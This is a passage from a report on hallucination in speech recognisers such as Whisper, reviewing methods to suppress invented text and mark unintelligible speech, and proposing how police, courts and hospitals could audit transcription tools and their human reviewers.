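The model's internal values were more informative. Nesterenko and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads these values, to predict how often the model would invent an answer before it produced any text. The probe scored 0.773 at picking out the questions that the model would answer anyway, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This estimate is rough because one of the two groups the probe had to separate contained only 25 questions. The test also involved answering questions, which is a different task from transcription.

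Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, found stronger signals in Whisper large-v3. They collected 400 clips of speech and 400 of noise, music and other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A probe of the decoder's middle layers separated speech from non-speech with 100 percent accuracy. Whisper can therefore transcribe a dog's bark as a sentence even when its internal values distinguish the bark from speech.

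They also trained probes to separate Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst. The probes were right 93.4 percent of the time on audiobooks and 88.1 percent on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. This task was easier than a transcript reviewer's because it left out transcripts with only one or two errors. A probe that scores the whole transcript also doesn't show which words to mark.

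### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

Most methods for reducing hallucination deal with silence and noise, where the correct output is empty. The obvious method is to train the recogniser on non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper turbo that the developer Mesolitica had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio. This version wrote words for 9.3 percent of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7 percent for the original turbo.

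That version also missed real speech. When a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper often invents, that version recovered 41.1 percent of them, compared with 68.0 percent for turbo. The clips were in 83 languages, so the extra training on Malay may explain part of the loss. But a recogniser that learns only that "thank you for watching" is wrong during noise may learn to suppress the phrase even when someone says it.

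Zolkepli therefore added 22,845 training clips in which synthetic voices spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He trained 33 pairs of models from large-v3, with these clips as the only difference within each pair. In 31 pairs, the model trained with the clips wrote words for a smaller share of real clips that contained no voice, and in 32 it recovered a larger share of the spoken phrases.

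The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of clips of room tone, down from 61.9 percent, and for 47.8 percent of voice-free clips from real recordings, down from 99.9 percent. It also recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8 percent. But its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 percent. The version without the added speech wrote words for fewer of the real voice-free clips, 15.0 percent, but recovered 51.1 percent of the phrases.

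Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) show in *The Null Token Knows* that suppressing invented text can quickly start to remove real speech too. They tested Whisper small on 630 non-speech clips and 430 speech clips, changing only the score of the marker that ends a transcript. The unmodified model wrote text for 96.2 percent of the non-speech clips. Adding 5 to the marker's raw score, which multiplies its odds by about 148, reduced this to 24.3 percent but left 7.4 percent of the speech clips empty. Retraining the part of the model that calculates the score reduced invented text to 0.2 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the retrained model as nearly free of hallucination, even though it left 67.7 percent of the speech clips empty.

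### Filtering out silence before transcription

Voice-activity detection leaves the recogniser unchanged. A separate program finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. In the study by Borodin and colleagues, one such detector reduced invented text to 1.3 percent while rejecting at most 10 percent of the speech clips. They chose the detector's setting using the same clips, so it may do worse on other recordings.

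Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested a detector with WhisperX, a program built around Whisper. Across three collections of environmental sounds, WhisperX produced text for an average of 5.24 percent of clips, compared with about 47 percent for ordinary Whisper. It rejected none of the audiobook clips and had a lower word error rate. Deleting phrases on a list of common inventions reduced ordinary Whisper's average only to about 44 percent, because many inventions were not on the list.

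Speech detectors don't work equally well on all sounds. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Silero, a widely used detector, correctly classified only 61 percent of the clips in one collection of environmental noises. Detectors can easily avoid rejecting speech in audiobooks, but they may treat a faint voice recorded under a coat as background noise. The transcript would then omit the voice without marking the gap.

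### Changing the parts that produce the inventions

Other researchers have tried to find and change the parts of Whisper most involved in hallucination. Wang and colleagues examined large-v3's attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention modules. Each decoder layer has 20 heads, and the researchers switched them off by number, one at a time. Switching off three together reduced the share of city-noise clips for which the model produced text from 99.97 to 24.10 percent, but it also raised the word error rate.

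They then switched the heads back on and trained only those three, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The model produced text for 15.51 percent of the clips, and WER rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training the whole decoder in this way almost eliminated invented text but raised the WER on real speech to 100 percent. The three-head version was still no better than Conformer-CTC, a recogniser with a different design, which produced text for 13.52 percent of the same clips without any special training.

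*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* describes a way to reduce hallucination by changing Whisper's internal values while it runs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts these values into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For large-v3, it turns 1,280 values into 10,240 features, with 50 active. The researchers trained a classifier to find the ten features that best predicted hallucination, shifted those features away from hallucination, and converted the result back into Whisper's internal values.

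Across 26,963 non-speech clips, this reduced the hallucination rate from 86.88 to 27.33 percent. The word error rate on harder audiobooks rose from 4.02 to 7.58 percent, although the paper's abstract describes the rise in word error rate as small. On Mandarin speech, the character error rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 60 percent. Part of that increase came from the autoencoder, which had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

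Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead remove a component of Whisper's internal values. They compared the values for noises that led to invented text with those for noises that Whisper correctly left blank, and found the four directions in which the two groups differed most. If h is the list of values at one layer and B holds those directions, their method replaces h with h − (hBᵀ)B. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is horizontal, the result is (0, 4). This raises the probability Whisper assigns to nobody speaking, so its built-in check rejects more of the noise.

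Applying this to every recording worsens the transcription of real speech, so the gated version applies it only when Whisper's initial no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table compares results for large-v3 on the same city noises and audiobooks.

| Change to Whisper | Noise clips with text | WER, clear audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
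| Three heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
| Autoencoder steering, two layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
| Projection, gated | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |
| Projection, always on | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% |

The starting rates differ because the studies applied different silence checks before counting, so the reductions are only roughly comparable. With gated projection, text remained for an average of 4.09 percent of clips across the three sound collections, little better than the 5.24 percent with WhisperX. Gated projection also rejected 2.86 percent of the clear audiobook clips and 1.40 percent of the harder ones, while WhisperX rejected none. For most users, a good speech detector is probably the better first step.

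### Half-heard speech needs a mark

When someone is speaking but the words are unclear, an empty output is also wrong, because readers will take it to mean that nobody spoke. Borodin and colleagues excluded invented words mixed into real speech because they knew of no clean way to detect them. Even a perfect speech detector would not prevent those inventions, since it would correctly pass the speech to the recogniser.

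Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounded like a more plausible one, for example "white lice" where the context suggested "white rice". Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. The speech in these recordings is clear, so a method that only suppresses text during noise would not prevent these errors.

Xiong and colleagues address this more directly by adding an acoustic check to the training reward. Qwen2-Audio produced eight transcripts of each recording, and a smaller recogniser scored how well each one fitted the audio. The smaller recogniser spells words letter by letter from the sound and is less influenced by which word sequences are likely. The reward combined this score with word error rate (WER). The smaller recogniser was needed only for training.

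Compared with training on WER alone, this reduced inserted words by 28.3 percent on close-microphone recordings of meetings and by 22.3 percent on distant-microphone ones. WER fell from 35.89 to 34.71 percent on the distant recordings and did not change detectably on the close ones. The model also left out 77 more words on the close recordings and 320 more on the distant ones, out of 78,360 in each. On noise with the rhythm and loudness of speech but no words, its output fell by 85 to 90 percent. The model had learned to write less when the evidence was weak, but a reader still could not tell where it had left words out.

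Huang and colleagues trained the smallest version of Whisper, a speech recogniser, to mark what it could not make out. They ran it on recordings with known transcripts, replaced its errors with a placeholder, and trained it on the result. They then used reinforcement learning with RAS as the reward. On clear audiobooks, the share of words it got right barely changed, from 93.6 to 93.8 percent, while the penalty for errors and marks fell from 7.6 to 5.7 points per 100 words. Simply replacing low-confidence words with placeholders reduced the penalty only to 7.0.

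On speech that mixed English and Mandarin, the trained model got 73.9 percent of the words right, up from 58.7 percent for the original, so its recognition of this kind of speech had also improved. The reinforcement learning stage raised this share from 65.2 to 73.9 percent, but also raised the penalty from 24.7 to 29.4 points. The researchers explain that the model learned to write more words when the expected gain outweighed the risk, which a threshold of 0.25 encourages.

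The placeholders in the training data showed where a small recogniser had failed, which is often not where people find speech unintelligible. A larger recogniser or a careful listener might transcribe some of those words easily. None of these studies trained a recogniser on spans people had marked as unintelligible, although transcripts such as those of Chicago police radio contain many. Such training would also need examples of faint but recoverable speech, just as Zolkepli needed recordings of people saying "thank you for watching". Otherwise the recogniser might learn to mark every quiet voice as unintelligible.

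A tool could also combine methods that already exist. If a detector or probe found no speech, the tool would write nothing. If it found speech, the tool would print the words if they passed the threshold, or a mark with start and end times if they did not. The speech detector could still miss a faint voice, so the tool should mark doubtful cases too. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala similarly suggest that users keep rejected segments and flag them for review.

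### Whether heavy marking makes a transcript useless

A cautious recogniser could fill a poor recording's transcript with marks, and Whisper's confidence scores make this a real problem. Huo and colleagues found an equal error rate of 25 percent for tokens in mild noise. If a 1,000-word transcript had 100 wrong words, a cut-off with that error rate would replace 75 of them with marks, but it would also replace 225 of the 900 correct words and leave 25 wrong ones in place.

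Whether marking is worthwhile depends on c, the harm done by each mark. Without marks, the errors do 100 units of harm. With them, the total is 25 + 300c, which is lower whenever c is below 0.25. If c is 0.1, the total is 55, so marking is clearly better for evidence. For video captions it might be worse. A recogniser that separated right words from wrong ones more accurately would need fewer marks, so improving that separation matters more than raising the threshold.

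The tool could also store its guesses separately and let investigators search them, so that a search for "gun" would still find a doubtful passage. The investigator would then listen to the passage, but the search term would already have suggested a word, so somebody who had not seen the guess should make the transcript for court. In the example above, the marks would cover about 30 percent of the words, and a reviewer could replay those passages in much less time than the whole recording.

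A partial transcript can be useful for research as well. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) used a trained classifier with Whisper on long recordings made around children. Its estimates of word frequency were relatively accurate, especially for words that appeared several times. Rare words remained a problem because recognisers may replace them with common ones. That would matter more in a criminal case, where the disputed word may be a rare name.

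Marks don't stop readers from guessing. Someone who reads "He put the [unintelligible] in the car" and knows that police found a gun there may fill in "gun" herself. But she and any lawyer who wants to challenge her reading can see that the word did not come from the recogniser.

### Showing doubt in an image

An image tool can show uncertainty by generating several versions of the same picture. Suppose it makes eight enlargements of a blurry frame. At one pixel, four have a brightness of 0 and four a brightness of 200, so the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also 100. At another pixel, all eight values lie between 98 and 102, so the standard deviation is at most 2. The average image looks grey at both pixels, but a map of the standard deviations shows that the versions differ widely only at the first.

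In an enhanced image, the nearest equivalent to "[unintelligible]" would be to leave the recorded pixels visible as large blocks wherever the tool's versions of the image differ by more than a set limit. The viewer would then see sharp detail only where the tool produced it consistently. As with a transcript, the right limit depends on how much worse a false detail is than a missing one.

A map of pixel differences can be misleading. If an object has the same shape in every version but sits one pixel further left in some, its outline will look uncertain even though the versions agree on what it is. Changing an R to a B on a number plate may alter only a few pixels, so the map may barely show it. It is often better to compare the details that matter, such as the characters read from each version of the plate. If five versions give B, B, R, B and H for one character, the tool should list all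 three letters or leave the character blank.

The proportions can be treated as probabilities only if someone has tested the tool on similar images with known content. Without that test, three Bs out of five don't mean a 60 percent chance of a B. As with repeated audio restorations, disagreement among the results is a reason for doubt, but the results can all agree and still be wrong.

Showing jurors several sharp versions could also influence what they see in the original. In the experiments with the Bain call, hearing a more plausible phrase first did little to stop listeners from accepting the false confession afterwards. Viewers should at least see and describe the recorded frame before they see any enlargements.

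## Auditing tools and checking their output

A recogniser that marks doubtful speech well in its developer's tests may still produce unmarked guesses when it transcribes a police force's body-camera footage or a hospital's consultations. The buyer can find out only by testing it on that kind of recording. *Validation and verification* (2025), the College of Policing's guidance for police in England and Wales, says that forces should test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has already been tested. A court or hospital could run much the same audit.

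### Recordings with known content

An audit needs recordings that resemble real ones but have known content. A police force could ask volunteers to act out interviews, roadside stops and conversations in a car, and record them with its usual equipment and with a small microphone on each speaker's collar. The tool receives only the usual recording. Transcribers make the reference transcript from the collar recordings, and the speakers check it soon afterwards. A hospital could do the same with staff playing patients, which avoids using confidential consultations.

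The reference transcript shows what people said, but not whether anyone could make it out from the usual recording. At least two other listeners therefore need to transcribe the usual recording without hearing the clean one. If they can't reach a reliable reading of a span, auditors treat it as unintelligible.

Some test recordings should include long stretches without speech, where Whisper is especially likely to invent text. In others, a slammed door or a siren should cover words completely. Some of the covered words should be unlikely ones, such as "gum" in a conversation about weapons, because a tool that fills in words from context will often get the likely ones right. The test also needs faint but understandable speech, to catch a tool that drops or flags all quiet speech.

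Artificial noise is useful because the auditor can control the amount, but the test should also include real recordings, since a tool can do much worse on them, as the number-plate tests showed. The buyer should run the test on recordings the vendor has never had, rather than leave it to the vendor as Ontario did.

### Separate rates for separate errors

Word error rate treats a guess and a gap alike, so the auditor should count them separately.

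| Rate | What the auditor counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Unintelligible spans for which the tool wrote words | All unintelligible spans |
| Silent omission | Unintelligible spans left out without a mark | All unintelligible spans |
| Correct marking | Unintelligible spans marked as such | All unintelligible spans |
| False marking | Clear words replaced by a mark | All clear words |
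| Invention in silence | Clips without speech for which the tool wrote words | All clips without speech |

The rates for guessing, silent omission and correct marking add up to 100 percent. If a tool writes both words and a mark in one span, the auditor should count the span as a guess, since readers will see words that nobody can confirm.

In the York study by Harrington and colleagues, CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of the 69 unintelligible spans (a guessing rate of 83 percent), silently omitted 12 (a silent omission rate of 17 percent) and marked none (a correct marking rate of zero). The correct and false marking rates mean little without each other, because a tool that never marks anything scores zero on both and one that replaces the entire transcript with marks scores 100 percent on both.

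Overall accuracy would conceal a tool's failure to mark unintelligible speech. If 2 percent of a recording is unintelligible, a tool that never marks anything is still 98 percent accurate. For similar reasons, the College of Policing warns against using accuracy to assess tools that detect rare events, and recommends precision and recall. Here, recall is the correct marking rate, meaning the share of unintelligible speech that the tool marks, and precision is the share of its marks that fall on speech people could not make out.

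Some guesses in unintelligible spans may be right, since Whisper has beaten human listeners in several kinds of noise. The auditor can use the collar microphones to count the correct guesses, and a high share would be a good reason to let investigators search them all. The auditor should report that share separately and still count each span as a guess, because in a real case nobody could confirm a particular guess from the recording.

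### How many clips are enough

The 83 percent figure comes from 57 of 69 spans. The Wilson interval, a common way to calculate the uncertainty, has the limits [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where p is the observed share, n is the number of spans and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Here the limits are 72 and 90 percent. The true uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes independent spans and these came from thirteen men.

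Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would require roughly 220 spans, or about three and a half hours of similar speech at the rate the thirteen men produced spans.

A test can miss rare inventions. If a tool invents content in 1 percent of clips, the chance that 100 clips contain no inventions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so a vendor could run the test in good faith and report a perfect result. The chance falls below 5 percent at 299 clips, so an auditor needs about 300 clips without an invention to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate after n clips without an invention is 3/n. If the auditor finds one invention, the same claim requires about 475 clips in total.

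Even a rate of 1 percent may be too high, because an hour of audio contains 360 ten-second clips and would have three or four inventions on average. The 300 clean clips amount to only 50 minutes of audio. To show that a tool invents content less than once in ten hours, an auditor would need about 30 hours of audio with no inventions. For long covert recordings, a rate per hour is more informative than a rate per clip.

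### Speakers, repeated runs and new versions

A tool can work well on average but badly for a particular group. The College of Policing recommends dividing the test data by group, including groups with few examples in the tool's training data. For speech, that means testing the tool on local accents, second-language speakers, and people who stammer or have aphasia. A stroke clinic would need many more recordings of people with aphasia than a police force would.

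Each group needs its own 300 clean clips to support the 1 percent claim, and comparing groups takes far more. An auditor would need about 9,000 segments per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the AphasiaBank audit (1.7 versus 1.2 percent). Few hospitals could check that many, but they could compare more common errors, such as wrong words and missed speech.

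The number of speakers matters as much as the number of minutes, because one person can have several times the usual error rate, as Matthew did in the York recordings. A force would therefore learn more from ten minutes each of thirty people than from 100 minutes each of three.

The listeners who decide which spans are unintelligible should know the accents too. Harrington found in her doctoral thesis that transcripts were substantially worse for unfamiliar accents. Listeners from elsewhere might label ordinary Bradford speech unintelligible, and a tool would then score well in the audit for marking it unintelligible too.

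The College also advises running a generative tool several times on the same material. If a tool invents content in half of its runs on a clip, a single run will miss the problem half the time, but five runs will all miss it only once in 32 times. Running 60 clips five times doesn't replace testing 300 different clips, however, because the repeats add no new speakers or sounds.

Auditors should retest each new version of a tool. Whisper's inventions on one set of segments fell sharply within eight months, but an update could just as easily make a tool worse. The auditor should run the old and new versions on the same clips and look at those whose results changed. For example, ten clips that were clean might now contain inventions, while two that contained inventions are now clean. If the versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 4 percent, so this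 result would justify delaying the update.

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) tells forces to watch for suppliers' upgrades, retest at regular intervals and set thresholds that trigger a review. Since an online service can change without notice, a force could also run the same small set of clips through it every week. This takes little time, because recognisers can work hundreds of times faster than people speak, and staff need to examine only the transcripts that have changed.

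### Listening before reading

A person who checks a transcript while listening may hear the words on the page even if the speaker said something else. To limit this, two transcribers who know nothing about the case should each listen to the recording and write down what they hear before seeing the machine's version or each other's. They should then compare their transcripts, listen again where they differ, and mark any passage they can't agree on.

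They should open the machine transcript only after that. If it contains a word they both missed, they should record that the word came from the software. If they later receive names or other case details, they should log every change they make afterward. According to Harrington, forensic experts work similarly and usually receive relevant details only after several drafts.

A survey she cites found that experts differ on whether two people should make separate transcripts or one should check the other's. Separate transcripts protect better against priming because neither transcriber sees the other's draft, but both may still make the same error if they expect the same common phrase.

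These steps are slow. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary transcription takes 4 to 10 times the length of the recording, compared with the 60 to 100 times mentioned earlier for indistinct audio. The table shows the resulting transcription times, excluding the time needed to compare the transcripts.

| Task | Approximate working time |
|---|---|
| One transcript of an hour of ordinary speech | 4–10 hours |
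| Two independent transcripts of that hour | 8–20 hours |
| Two independent transcripts of a disputed two-minute indistinct passage | 4–7 hours |
| Two listeners transcribing 300 indistinct ten-second clips for an audit | 100–170 hours |

This is feasible for a disputed passage, an audit or a random sample of routine work, but no hospital could do it for every consultation. Harrington argues that any dispute over a transcript should be settled before the jury sees it, because jurors who need a transcript to understand a recording cannot judge that transcript. She would not leave the decision to judges either, because they can also be primed.

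### Measuring the reviewers

People checking automatic transcripts can miss errors that change the meaning. In an experiment Harrington described to the House of Lords, a speaker said "But yeah, no" and the software transcribed it as "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40 percent of participants corrected it, although their task was to find errors. The later pilot study had similar results. Harrington and colleagues also cite research on overreliance on machine output and a warning that reviewers may check less carefully once they consider a tool broadly accurate.

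Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each independently caught 40 percent of errors, together they would still miss 36 percent, and probably more if both had read the same draft.

An organisation can test its own reviewers by seeding copies of machine transcripts with wrong words and counting how many the reviewers correct. Reviewers should know that this happens but not where. The seeded errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as a changed pronoun or a missing "not", rather than obvious absurdities like Axon's "highly trained squirrels". Some should be plausible words placed where the speech is unintelligible, which reviewers should replace with a mark saying so.

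If reviewers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors, their catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 29 to 53 percent. If they also correct 12 real errors, the transcripts contained an estimated 30 real errors (12/0.4), of which 18 remain. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 11 to 30 remaining errors. These estimates are too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones.

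Seeding false words adds little to the reviewers' work, but somebody has to write them, record their positions and make sure none reaches a case file. Seeding practice copies is safer than seeding live evidence. The test should also flag some correct words as doubtful, to see whether reviewers agree too readily, as the clinicians in Fox and colleagues' study may have done.

### Records to keep

Nobody can check a disputed word later unless the organisation has kept the material that produced it.

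| Record | What it helps someone establish |
|---|---|
| Original recording | Whether the words fit the sound |
| First output, before editing | Whether software or a person introduced the words |
| Tool and model version | Which audit results apply |
| Settings and file conversions | Whether the tool produces the words again under the same conditions |
| Prompts, word lists and typed notes | Whether somebody suggested the words to the tool |
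| Reviewers' drafts and changes, with times | Whether they heard the words before reading them |

An organisation should keep the first output even when it has recorded the version and settings, because the supplier may withdraw an online model and the same settings may give different text on another day. California already requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report. For an AI scribe, the records should include both the transcript and the draft note, so a reviewer can tell whether the speech recogniser or the language model made an error.

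Storing the audio is cheap, since an hour of uncompressed speech at a quality suitable for recognition takes about 115 megabytes. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping it, especially in medicine, where Nabla defended deleting its recordings for privacy reasons. A hospital could keep the audio under restricted access until the deadline for complaints has passed, or keep only a random sample with patients' consent. The sample would be enough to estimate error rates but would rarely help a particular patient dispute a note.

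### What British public bodies measure

Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise their meetings with people under supervision. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published in August, counts more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and late July 2026. The ministry assumes the tool saves ten minutes per meeting, and so estimates a total saving of about 200,000 hours. It warns that the estimate does not account for differences in summary quality. Its published quality checks cover how it counted the meetings and whether the trends looked right.

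Harrington and colleagues pointed out in November that the ministry's regular figures contain no measure of accuracy, and the August release has none. But the courts minister, Sackman (2026), in *Criminal Proceedings*, told Parliament that testing of AI transcription in the immigration and asylum tribunal "evidenced strong accuracy". Without an error rate and a description of the recordings, a lawyer can't judge what that means for a particular transcript. The ministry is studying whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts, which would require measuring the tool's accuracy there.

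In October, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presented Justice Transcribe as a practical example for other public bodies. The office audits government spending, and its case study covers how the project was run, tested and evaluated. Citing the case study, Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year and that staff felt they were producing better records. At June and July's rate of use, the ministry's ten-minute assumption would give about 430,000 hours a year, so the 450,000 estimate may rest on a similar assumption.

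Staff opinions are useful evidence about workload, but an officer who doesn't notice an invented sentence won't rate the record lower for it. Staff also can't report an invention they haven't noticed, so the same limit applies to the government's statement in *Prisons and probation* that the national launch of Justice Transcribe and three other services had "no reported incidents".

Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the department checked 203 AI summaries and 45 failed (22 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 28 percent). The department has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how many failures involved invented content, but the sample was large enough to reveal a substantial problem. Illingworth adds that asylum seekers can correct the interview record but can't see the summary that the decision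 maker reads, so the people best placed to notice a false statement about their lives have no chance to check it.

The College of Policing's guidance comes closer to a proper audit, with its advice on local data, repeated runs and retesting. But its example for generative tools can miss transcription errors. A force gives the same interview transcript to the tool and to an employee, each writes a witness statement, and an expert chooses between the two without knowing which is which. If the transcript has "gun" where the speaker said "gum", both statements will repeat the error, and the expert may prefer the more fluent one. To catch such errors, the comparison should start from the recording.

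The College says forces are "not looking for perfection" when they compare a tool with a person. That is reasonable, since people make errors too. But people and software make different errors, so forces should measure the same separate error rates for both.

The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) says a person who understands the tool's risks must make the final decision. *Ongoing monitoring* adds that each force should set the level of human oversight for each tool. Neither guide includes blind listening or a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so a force could follow both and still rely on checks that miss most serious errors.

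Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* describes a report that recommends independent national evaluation of police AI tools beyond facial recognition. Shared tests would spare police forces some of the cost, but each force would still need to try a tool on its own recordings.

The probation service could also audit a sample of its meetings. If meetings last half an hour, making two independent transcripts of each of 300 meetings would take 1,200 to 3,000 hours, or 0.6 to 1.5 percent of the 200,000 hours that the ministry estimates the tool has saved. If the service had kept the recordings, this sample would be enough to estimate how many summaries contain invented statements.
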